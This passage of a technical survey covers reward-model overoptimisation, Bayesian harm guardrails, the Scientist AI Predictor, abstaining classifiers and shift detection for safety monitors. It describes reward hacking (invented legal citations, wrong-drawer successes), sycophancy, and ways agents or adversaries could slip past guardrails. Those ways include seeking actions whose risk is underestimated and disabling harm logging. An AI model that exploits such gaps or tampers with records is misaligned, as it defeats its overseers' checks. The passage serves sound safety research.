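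A second experiment used only the 1,758 training problems that the small model mostly failed. The judge gave the solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The model still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% using the answer key, and the difference was within the margin of error. Exploitation probably does not explain the judge's overconfidence, since the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the calibration data, which contained problems of mixed difficulty. On this account, the overconfidence came from a shift in the prompts, which the developers chose. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

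This result is good evidence that a strong judge can withstand moderate optimisation by a weak model. Training made the model's solutions about a quarter longer on average, but changed its accuracy by less than 5 points. The optimisation was brief, with one training run per reward, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the model it trained, so the result doesn't show what would happen over thousands of steps or with a model as capable as the judge. Maths answers are also easier to judge than helpfulness or harm.

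### Limiting divergence from the starting policy

The most common safeguard is to keep the chatbot close to its starting point, where the reward model is assumed to be accurate. The KL penalty does this only loosely, because it limits an average and does not cap the density ratio (how many times more likely an answer becomes). If training raises a one-in-a-million answer to 10% of outputs and leaves the others in proportion, that answer becomes 100,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 1.06. Best-of-7 selection has about the same divergence but makes no answer more than 7 times as likely.

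The coverage measure C rises much more, to about 10,000. This is one reason Huang and colleagues use a different penalty, the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. They cite an earlier proof that a KL-penalised policy can fall short of the best achievable guarantee whatever value of β the developer picks.

Either penalty helps little if the reward model is already wrong about common outputs, as Robometer was. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed their growth. Policies trained with Robometer ended about as far from their starting point as policies trained with rewards that didn't cause these failures, so a developer could not have told the two apart by divergence alone.

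A limit has a cost as well, because it also excludes good answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

### Pessimism without a divergence limit

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to remove this drawback by building the pessimism into the reward model. They train an ordinary reward model further so that it still predicts the human choices but gives low scores, relative to a set of reference answers, to the answers that best-of-N selection picks using the model itself. An answer can then keep a high score only if the human comparisons support it.

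On a standard data set of summaries, best-of-N beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues also trained a model against the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. It moved far from the starting policy but still performed about as well as the best existing methods, or better, so distance from the starting policy seems to be a crude measure of danger.

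Their theorem guarantees performance comparable to best-of-N selection with any other reward model, as long as the preference data cover the answers that this selection would produce. Zhu and colleagues need a similar assumption. Pessimism protects against answers that look good because data on them are sparse, but it can't find good answers that the data don't cover.

Pessimism also works only if the reward model is uncertain where it is wrong. If many comparisons consistently favour letters that cite laws, real or invented, the reward model will score invented citations highly with little uncertainty, and pessimism will not lower those scores. The drawer problem looks similar, since Robometer recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. Luo and colleagues solved it by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each run, they put every object that the instruction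 did not name back in its original place in the simulator and rendered the images again. Wrong-drawer failures then rose no more than they did with the simulator's own record. This fix requires a simulator and has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot's answers.

### Refitting on fresh outputs

The remaining option is to collect new labels as the chatbot changes and refit the reward model. In principle this suits the problem well, because optimisation makes the reward model's mistakes easier to find. Only about one in 1,000 random parcel drafts cites the invented law, but after best-of-100 selection about 95 in 1,000 letters do, so a modest batch of labels would expose the error. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the new comparisons deliberately, by having people compare the pairs of answers whose difference in features the existing data cover worst. In their four-answer example, that would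 mean comparing B with C.

Some evidence suggests that labels on the system's own outputs work. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier on simulator labels for the drawer task and used it as the reward. They started from a policy for which Robometer had amplified wrong-drawer failures. Training with the classifier raised the success rate without increasing those failures.

Human labels are slow to collect, and refitting a large reward model at every step takes a lot of compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which needs less compute because it updates only a small part of the reward model after each training step. It also gives the reward model access to the chatbot's internal states. R2M uses no new human labels. It trains on one pair from each group of answers to a prompt, treating the answer the reward model scored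 highest as the winner and the one scored lowest as the loser.

Adding R2M to a standard training method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0%. But if the top-scoring letter cites an invented law, R2M labels it the winner and the update reinforces the mistake. The theory for R2M does not rule out this failure, because its bound on the reward model's error, though tighter than the bound for an ordinary reward model, has the same term for the shift in the chatbot's outputs.

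With real labels, each refit restores accuracy only for the policy that produced the latest outputs. Further optimisation changes the policy again, so the developer has to keep the steps between refits small or keep labelling. The labellers must also be able to recognise the mistake. If the people reading the letters don't check whether the cited law exists, new comparisons will favour invented citations as strongly as the old ones did. Flattery is similarly hard to correct because the people giving feedback may like it. A prominent example is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, discussed in "Evidence from deployed systems".

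## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

A monitor trained only on English posts ends up with one rule for Korean posts, although other rules fit its labels just as well. A Bayesian method keeps all of these rules, weights them according to the data, and can then act on whichever predicts the most harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this idea to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that look too risky. The guardrail leans toward overestimating harm, much as pessimistic reward models lean toward underestimating quality.

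They explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories of how the world works. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member with the right theory is in the minority. Going by the most worried member never underestimates the risk, but a large committee will usually include somebody who thinks everything is dangerous. They therefore propose going by the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

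### Theories and their weights

A theory, written τ, gives a probability to every possible series of observations. It also gives a probability $h_\tau(a)$ that action a causes harm. The prior $w_0(\tau)$ is the theory's weight before any data arrive, and the posterior $w_t(\tau)$ is its weight after t observations. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$w_t(\tau)=\frac{w_0(\tau)\,L_t(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}w_0(\tau')\,L_t(\tau')},$$

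where $L_t(\tau)$ is the probability of the observations so far under theory τ.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a shop's servers and plans to install a large software patch, which might destroy customer records. The developers consider three theories of how fragile the servers are. The theories differ in how often a routine patch sets off a warning and in how likely the large patch is to do harm.

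| Theory | Prior | Warnings per routine patch | Harm from the large patch | Posterior after 1 warning in 10 patches | Posterior after 30 warnings in 100 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1% | 71.5% | under 0.001% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10% | 24.8% | 15% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.7% | 85% |

After one warning in ten patches, the posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 5.4%. A guardrail that blocks actions when this average exceeds 20% would allow the large patch, but if theory C is true, the risk is 60%. This data would not be very unusual under C, since exactly one warning in ten patches would occur 12% of the time.

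### A bound for independent observations

More data would eventually correct this mistake. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1, a property called posterior consistency. Bengio and colleagues derive it from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob. The derivation requires that the list of theories be countable, that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations, and that the true theory be on the list with a prior above zero.

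They then define a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability:

$$\tilde\tau_t=\arg\max_{\tau}\;w_t(\tau)\,h_\tau(a).$$

Writing τ* for the true theory, they prove that with probability 1 there is some number N such that

$$h_{\tau^{*}}(a)\;\le\;h_{\tilde\tau_t}(a)\quad\text{for all } t\ge N.$$

By posterior consistency, the true theory eventually has the largest weight. After that, another theory can have a larger product of weight and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher than the true theory's.

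Before that point the bound can fail. After one warning in ten patches, the products are 0.7% for A, 2.5% for B and 2.2% for C, so the cautious theory is B. The risk under B is 10%, and the guardrail would still approve the patch. After 30 warnings in 100 patches, the cautious theory is C and the guardrail blocks the patch.

The theorem does not specify N, and nobody can observe whether the data have passed it. Reaching N takes longer when the theories' predictions are more similar. If C is true, it needs about 39 patches on average to overcome B's initial threefold advantage. If B had predicted warnings after 29% of patches, C would need more than 4,500.

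### A bound that holds at all times

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore also consider theories that assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations. Such a theory can describe how users will change over time or how servers will respond to earlier patches, so the data can shift without violating any assumption.

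Without independence, the posterior may never settle on the true theory. However, the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. For any δ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big[\,w_t(\tau^{*})\ge\delta\,w_0(\tau^{*})\ \text{ for all } t\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The reason is that $1/w_t(\tau^{*})$ does not increase on average when the true theory generates the data. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its purchase price, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling if it reached that level. In the patch example, C starts with a weight of 10%. If C is true, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 0.5%.

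To use this result, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a set of plausible ones:

$$S_t^{\alpha}=\{\tau:\ w_t(\tau)\ \ge\ \alpha\cdot(\text{total weight of }\tau\text{ and every theory ranked above it})\}.$$

It then goes by the highest harm probability in the set. If α is below $\delta\,w_0(\tau^{*})$, then

$$\Pr\Big[\,h_{\tau^{*}}(a)\le\max_{\tau\in S_t^{\alpha}}h_\tau(a)\ \text{ for all } t \text{ and all } a\,\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

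The number α determines how implausible a theory must be before the guardrail excludes it. After one warning in ten patches, α = 0.5 leaves only A, and the risk estimate is 1%. With α = 0.1, A and B remain and the estimate is 10%. With α = 0.01, all three remain and the estimate is 60%, so the guardrail blocks the patch. For a 95% guarantee that covers C, α must be below 0.005.

The bound covers all actions at once, so it holds even if an agent looks for an action that the guardrail wrongly considers safe. The limit theorem for classifiers gave no such protection. The Bayesian bound can provide it because it relies on a much stronger assumption, that some theory on the list is right about every action.

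A developer does not know which theory is true, so α has to be set for the smallest prior among the theories that matter. A common kind of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 1,000 bits then has a prior of about $10^{-301}$, and α must be smaller still. Even with so small an α, evidence can remove false theories from the set, because it can reduce their weight exponentially. If C had this tiny prior and B an ordinary one, B would leave the set after roughly 50,000 routine patches. But an alarming theory that predicts the data as well as the truth does may never leave it. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

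### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with 10 slot-machine arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to an arm's average reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns about the true one from its rewards. It tends to choose the arms that it expects to give the highest reward. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the threshold therefore causes an explosion half the time. The game also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

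They ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared four guardrails. Each blocks an arm when its estimate of the harm probability exceeds a limit:

- the posterior average over all lists
- the cautious theory from the bound for independent data, although these data are not independent
- the plausible set, with various values of α
- the true harm probability, which a real guardrail would not have

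Even the guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per step, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a total risk of 93%. With a small limit, it allowed almost none. The guardrail that used the posterior average also prevented deaths at small limits, but at larger ones the agent died often and generally earned less than with the true probabilities.

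The plausible-set guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at the 10% limit very high values began to reduce it because games ended too early. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as restrictive as the plausible set with a low α.

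In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no blocking and no deaths. For large α, the plausible set overestimated the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but these overestimates were mostly for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think a developer can have both the guarantee and a useful agent, even in a game where the true theory is on the list, the computer can calculate the posterior exactly, and the agent sees every reward.

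### When the true theory is missing

Suppose the servers produce warnings after 10% of routine patches, as theory A predicts, but the large patch has a 90% chance of destroying the records. None of the three theories includes both facts. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on A, so the guardrail assigns more and more probability to the risk being 1%.

The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories about it, one that it favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other. If one theory implied that an action was safe and the other that it was dangerous, the guardrail's verdict could keep changing too.

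*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that this assumption contains most of the safety problem. To check it, a developer would have to verify that the list includes an adequate model of the world, at least for predicting harm. The critique is right about the proof, which gives no guarantee if the true theory is missing. A guardrail could still work in practice, because one theory in the plausible set that overestimates the risk is enough to block a dangerous action. But its safety would then depend on which wrong theories are on the list, which the theorem does not cover.

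### Harm that the data do not reveal

A theory on the list can also fail to gain weight relative to a rival, however much data arrives. Suppose a theory D predicts exactly the same warnings as A but gives the large patch a 90% chance of doing harm. Every observation changes the weights of A and D by the same factor, so their ratio stays at its prior value. The bound for independent data excludes this case by requiring different theories to make different predictions. Without that requirement, the bound would fail if D were true and its prior were a thousandth of A's, because the cautious theory would eventually be A and the risk estimate would stay at 1%.

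The bound that holds at all times does allow such pairs. With a small enough α, the plausible set keeps D, and the guardrail blocks the large patch even if A is true, because no routine patch can provide evidence against D. With a larger α, the set drops D, and the guardrail no longer protects against harm if D is true. To tell which theory is true, the developer would need observations on which the two disagree, such as a trial of the large patch on a copy of the servers.

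Another problem arises when harm goes unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which "harm" means that harm has happened with one in which it means that harm has been recorded. The two make identical predictions as long as the recording works. If it fails, for instance because a patch disables the program that logs lost records, the data start to match the second theory, and the first loses weight relative to it on average, perhaps dramatically. With further data, the guardrail would therefore learn that unrecorded harm does not count.

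The bound offers some protection before that happens. As α goes to zero, the probability that the plausible set contains both theories at every moment before the first failure tends to 1. If the theory of actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This argument no longer applies after a successful attempt. It also requires the theory of actual harm to have a positive prior, and people would have to ensure this without being able to point to any difference between the two theories in the existing data.

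### Computing the posterior

Computing exact weights for a realistic list of theories takes far too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them. They also need a fast way to find the most worrying plausible theory for each action. In a post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author of the paper agrees that obtaining such a Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and describes the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs", as opposed to a formal proof of safety.

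Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that, unlike in ordinary learning, the estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, without an unlimited supply of data. More powerful computers could therefore make the guardrail safer. But the estimator is a learned model, and the theorem does not cover its errors. An agent that proposes many actions may find the ones whose risk the estimator underestimates, much as best-of-N selection finds the answers that a reward model overrates. Bengio and colleagues also list this as an open problem.

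### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of a learned estimator in much more detail. It describes part of Scientist AI, a design the nonprofit LawZero is working on. The core of the design, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. A guardrail uses these estimates to decide whether releasing an answer or taking an action would raise the risk of harm too much.

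Two features of training are meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals. The training data separate facts from claims, so a false statement on a website is entered as a record that the website published it. Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The paper calls such a Predictor disinterested.

The target of training is a fixed posterior. The developers' choice of prior and data set determines a probability for every question, including questions about situations that nobody has labelled. Bengio and colleagues argue that this turns generalisation from training to deployment into the optimisation problem of matching the Predictor to the posterior as closely as possible.

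This improves on a classifier that needs a human label for every training example. Developers could in principle train the Predictor on any question they can write down, so training could include Korean posts or acts of sabotage. The paper requires training to give some minimum weight to questions about safety. If that weight is 1%, the Predictor's average loss on those questions is at most 100 times its overall loss.

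The Predictor still has to match the posterior on the questions that come up in use. The paper assumes that, as training continues, the share of deployment questions on which the two differ by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. This is convergence under the deployment distribution, which consistency under P could not guarantee. The accuracy claims are asymptotic in both data and computation, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on some rare questions. The paper does not cover adversarial questions. It also assumes that at least one correct causal model is available and that the mechanisms behind future events were already operating in the past.

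Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, even if the Predictor matches it perfectly. In the patch example, if the data and prior favour theory A, a perfect Predictor gives a risk of about 1%, whatever the large patch would actually do.

The main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden harmful goals. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. The theorem states that

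$$\Pr[\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}]\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the bound is 0.1%.

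The paper argues informally that these numbers are small, because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes and training provides no signal that favours them. In its example, a mental-health chatbot would have to get 10,000 dangerous replies past the guardrail. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of making them all would be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem does not assume independence, but this calculation does, and mistakes in a learned model often have a common cause. For example, a monitor that misreads one slang term misses every post that depends on it. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors need not be so rare if the relevant errors lie along directions that barely affect the training loss. Neither number can be calculated directly, and a search for dangerous Predictors could refute a low estimate but not confirm it.

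The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities, so a hazard to which the posterior assigns too little probability does not make a Predictor dangerous in this sense. A model may also contain information about a hazard that its answers leave out, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio argues that the Predictor might withhold knowledge but would not lie, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme. That is enough for a guardrail only if the withheld knowledge leaves the Predictor visibly uncertain, because a low estimate of harm would let the action through. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of a larger system and proposes adding other, partly independent controls.

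### Safety in the limit, and before it

For readers who doubt the argument about rare dangerous Predictors, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result in an appendix. Let $a(q)$ be the increase in the log-odds of harm from using predictor q behind the guardrail, compared with never answering at all. If the trained Predictor $q_t$ converges to the posterior $p_n$, then

$$a(q_t)\;\to\;a(p_n)\;\le\;A_{\text{safe}},$$

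where $A_{\text{safe}}$ is the largest increase that the designers accept. The convergence comes from the accuracy argument, while the inequality is an assumption about the ideal guardrail. It doesn't follow from checking each action separately, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one, as in the bandit game. There is also a small gap at the guardrail's cut-off. If the posterior's estimate for some action is exactly at the limit, tiny errors in the Predictor can keep changing the decision, so a designer would need a safety margin.

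A guarantee of safety in the limit still allows a disaster at some finite time. Cohen made this point years earlier in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post about AI systems that learn what people value. Even if such a system interprets all its evidence correctly, some possible series of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a minute but positive probability that they would write such a series. Nobody can therefore prove that the system is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, however, the rate of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner should be able to handle. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, and asked whether designers could aim for any formal guarantee stronger than safety in the limit.

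Several replies disputed the title. One commenter objected that the post shows only a lack of stronger results so far, and suggested looking for a bound showing that the system is nearly optimal by a given time with a given probability. Another doubted that a fatal series of bit flips would become likely over the lifetime of the universe, and added that a system with more data should need more false evidence to change its conclusions. This doesn't refute Cohen's argument, which needs only a positive probability, but it does show that the argument rules out little. The 2024 bound has a form that answers Cohen's question because, with probability 1 − δ, it holds at every moment. However, it requires the true theory to be on the list, and a theory that ignored corrupted memory would not be true in the required sense.

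Another reply proposed delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent hands the decision to a human advisor whenever it is not confident that an action is safe. The method's total loss relative to the best possible behaviour has a bound that grows with the number of hypotheses instead of the number of possible situations. The basic version requires a finite environment and an advisor who never makes an irreversible mistake and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. A later version allows a small probability that the advisor causes a disaster. Commenters disagreed about how realistic this is. One thought that returning to the best course after a mistake is usually impossible in the real world. The method's proponent replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences.

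## Abstention, shift detection and continued labelling

A monitor can also leave difficult cases to people, much as an agent in delegative reinforcement learning hands decisions to its advisor. This makes some guarantees possible without assuming that Q equals P. The monitor can abstain on inputs whose correct label the training data do not determine, but this leaves those inputs unanswered. Developers can test whether deployment data have shifted, though the test may miss some shifts. They can also keep labelling new inputs and retrain, which requires a steady supply of labels and does not prevent mistakes made before the monitor is retrained.

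### Answering only where the training data settle the verdict

Suppose a monitor gives each post a single score, and the correct rule is a threshold, with harmful posts above it and harmless ones below. In the training data, the highest-scoring harmless post is at −0.001 and the lowest-scoring harmful one is at 0.001. Every threshold in that gap fits the data, and they all classify posts outside it the same way. A learner that classifies posts outside the gap and abstains on those inside it therefore never makes a mistake, whatever distribution new posts come from.

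Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, study this strategy for any class of rules H. They collect all the rules in H that fit every training label. The inputs on which these rules all give the same verdict form the agreement region, and all other inputs form the disagreement region. If the correct rule belongs to H and the labels contain no errors, the correct rule is among those collected, so a unanimous verdict must be right. No learner can guarantee a correct verdict in the disagreement region, because for each input there, two rules that fit the labels give opposite verdicts and either could be the correct rule.

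In the one-dimensional example, the threshold is 0, training inputs are drawn uniformly from −½ to ½, and deployment inputs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. With 1,000 training examples, the gap around the threshold is about 0.002 wide on average. The learner then abstains on about 0.2% of inputs from P and only 0.1% of inputs from Q, even though half of the inputs from Q lie outside the training support. But if an opponent sent only posts from the gap, the learner would abstain on all of them.

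To predict the abstention rate for other classes, Balcan and colleagues consider all rules that differ from the correct one on at most a share r of inputs from P. Some inputs get a different verdict from at least one of these rules. Let Θ be the largest value, over all r above ε, of the probability of such inputs under Q divided by r. With enough training examples (a number proportional to 1/ε² for a given class),

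$$\Pr[\text{the learner answers an input from } Q]\;\ge\;1-\Theta\,\varepsilon-\delta.$$

In the threshold example, Θ is 1. For linear classifiers on certain well-behaved distributions, Θ grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, which is tolerable for an activation probe.

For more flexible classes, the abstention rate can be very high. If H contains every possible rule, the agreement region shrinks to the training inputs and the learner abstains on everything new. Large neural networks are closer to this extreme than to thresholds, and Balcan and colleagues leave open how to apply their method to them efficiently. Allowing for label errors also raises the rate. If the correct rule may disagree with 3% of the training labels, the learner has to consider every rule with up to 3% training error. In the threshold example, this raises abstention on inputs from P from about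 0.2% to about 6%, even if the labels are perfect.

### Looking at the deployment inputs first

Suppose that harmful posts occupy an unknown interval rather than everything above a threshold, and that every training post is harmless. The harmful interval could lie in any gap between training posts, so a learner that predicts only when the label is certain would abstain on every new post.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by tolerating a few mistakes and letting the learner examine a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs before it decides where to abstain. In the interval example, the learner abstains on all posts in any gap that contains more than k of the new posts, and calls all other posts harmless. The harmful interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes.

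Their general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment batch. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no such rule remains, which takes at most 1/ε rounds. The classifier can then be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch, because otherwise the search would have found the correct rule. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, so it seldom abstains on new inputs from P either.

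Suppose the correct rule belongs to a class of VC dimension d, and the learner has n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_Q[\text{wrong answer}]\le 2\varepsilon^{*},\quad \Pr_P[\text{abstention}]\le\varepsilon^{*},\quad \varepsilon^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

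For intervals, d is 2, and a million examples of each kind give an ε* of about 1.5% at 95% confidence. For a linear probe with 4,096 features, a million examples give an error bound above 100%, and a billion give one of about 5%. Because of the square root, the bound falls more slowly with added examples than in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this for every class.

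A second version of the theorem covers an opponent who chooses the batch with full knowledge of the trained classifier. Such an opponent could defeat the limit argument for shifted inputs. In this version, the learner decides where to abstain only after the opponent has committed to a batch. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues filled half of the test set with near-copies of images that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, an abstaining classifier that considers each image separately, failed on the copies. A simple version of the new method, which abstains on images that are easy to tell apart from the training data, kept both rates low.

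The theorem limits abstention on P, but on Q it allows much more:

$$\Pr_Q[\text{abstention}]\;\le\;\Pr_P[\text{abstention}]+d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

If 10% of deployment posts are Korean and none of the training posts are, the learner may abstain on all the Korean ones. If the training and deployment distributions do not overlap at all, it may abstain on everything. An opponent can no longer cause many wrong verdicts, but can still cause many abstentions, which leave moderators with a large number of posts to review.

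The method also needs its batch in advance. A forum can run it every night and review the rejected posts in the morning, but a chatbot has usually replied before a nightly batch is run. Label noise limits the method further. If the best rule in the class has a 3% error rate on both training and deployment data, no learner can guarantee that its deployment error rate and its abstention rate on P will both be below about 6%.

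### Abstaining according to the density ratio

A simpler rule is available to developers who know the density ratio ρ(x). They pick a number b, and the monitor answers each input with probability min(1, b/ρ(x)). An input that is ρ times as common in deployment then gets an answer at most b/ρ as often, so under covariate shift

$$\Pr_Q[\text{wrong answer}]\;\le\;b\,R_P(f).$$

This needs no upper bound on the density ratio and no assumption about the class of rules, and it also applies to excess risk. In the forum example, coded slang grew from 1% to 30% of posts, and the excess risk rose from 1 percentage point to 30. With b = 3, the monitor classifies one slang post in ten, and the excess risk is 3 points. Moderators have to judge the other slang posts, which make up 27% of all posts.

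If a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs a, the expected cost is at most

$$b\,R_P(f)+a\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max(0,\,1-b/\rho(X))\big],$$

and developers can choose the b that makes this smallest. The difficulty is again the ratio. It depends on a prediction of future inputs and on which features count. If each post carries its date, every new post lies outside the training support, and the monitor abstains on all of them.

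### Tests for a shift, and what they miss

Developers who cannot tolerate many abstentions may prefer to let the monitor answer every input and raise an alarm when the data change. A common test compares the monitor's recent scores with a stored set of earlier ones. For every cut-off, it computes the share of scores below the cut-off in each set. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, and the test raises an alarm when this statistic exceeds a limit.

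*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) tested shift detection on four classifiers, including the guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Each classifier was run with five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm went off an average of about 40 prompts after the shift began.

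Detection was quick, but the shifts were easy to see in the scores. The reference prompts were benign and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so even a perfect monitor would have set off the alarm by correctly scoring the shifted prompts higher. Leong states that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. False alarms also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like a real product's, unless the alarm's limit was set on representative traffic.

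The opposite error, missing a harmful shift, is more dangerous. Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, 950 are harmless and score 0.1, while 50 are harmful and score 0.9. Next month, 50 harmful posts in a new slang replace 50 of the harmless ones, and the monitor scores the new posts at 0.1 too. Recall drops from 100% to 50%, but no test on scores can detect the change because their distribution is the same as before.

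Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that a test on any summary that discards information can miss some shifts, because different input distributions can produce the same summary. Tests on the full input would detect the slang. But without labels, even these tests cannot detect a change in the correct verdicts. If the forum starts to allow an add-on and players keep writing the same posts about it, the correct verdicts on those posts change while the inputs stay the same.

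Many shifts are also harmless, and an alarm for each would be a nuisance. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore turned the idea behind Rejectron into a test called Detectron. It trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If they disagree unusually often, the training data no longer determine how a classifier should label those inputs. On images and tables of data, Detectron detected shifts more reliably than existing tests, especially with as few as ten new inputs.

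### Conformal prediction after an alarm

After an alarm, developers need a way to keep the monitor usable. Leong tried conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. The developer sets aside labelled calibration examples and measures how badly each example's true label fits the model's output. For a 90% guarantee with 999 examples, the cut-off is the 900th smallest misfit. For a new input, the set contains every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off. The monitor returns a label only if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise abstains.

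The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, provided the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so if only 1% are harmful, the sets could omit the correct label for every harmful input and still meet the guarantee.

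A shift breaks exchangeability. Under covariate shift, developers can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio, if they know that ratio. Leong estimated it by training a logistic regression to distinguish old inputs from new ones using the classifiers' internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration example almost no chance of coming from Q, and all the weights fell to the minimum that the program allowed. Because equal weights have the same effect as no weights, the correction did nothing, without any warning.

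When inputs shifted over time, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets containing the correct label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this measurement for the other shifts. It is unclear how far to trust the remedy, because compression makes old and new inputs overlap by discarding differences between them, some of which may matter for the verdict.

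### Estimating the error without labels

Ideally, a developer would get an estimate of the monitor's error on the new inputs as well as an alarm. One approach uses a second model, called a critic. For a monitor f and a critic g, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$D(g)=\Pr_Q[g(X)\neq f(X)]-\Pr_P[g(X)\neq f(X)].$$

Computing it takes no labels. If every input has a definite label and the critic happens to be the correct rule, D(g) equals the monitor's error under Q minus its error under P. So if the correct rule is among the possible critics,

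$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\max_g D(g).$$

Suppose a monitor's error under P is 2%, and the worst-case critic disagrees with the monitor on 1% of training inputs and 12% of deployment inputs. The monitor's error in deployment is then at most 13%.

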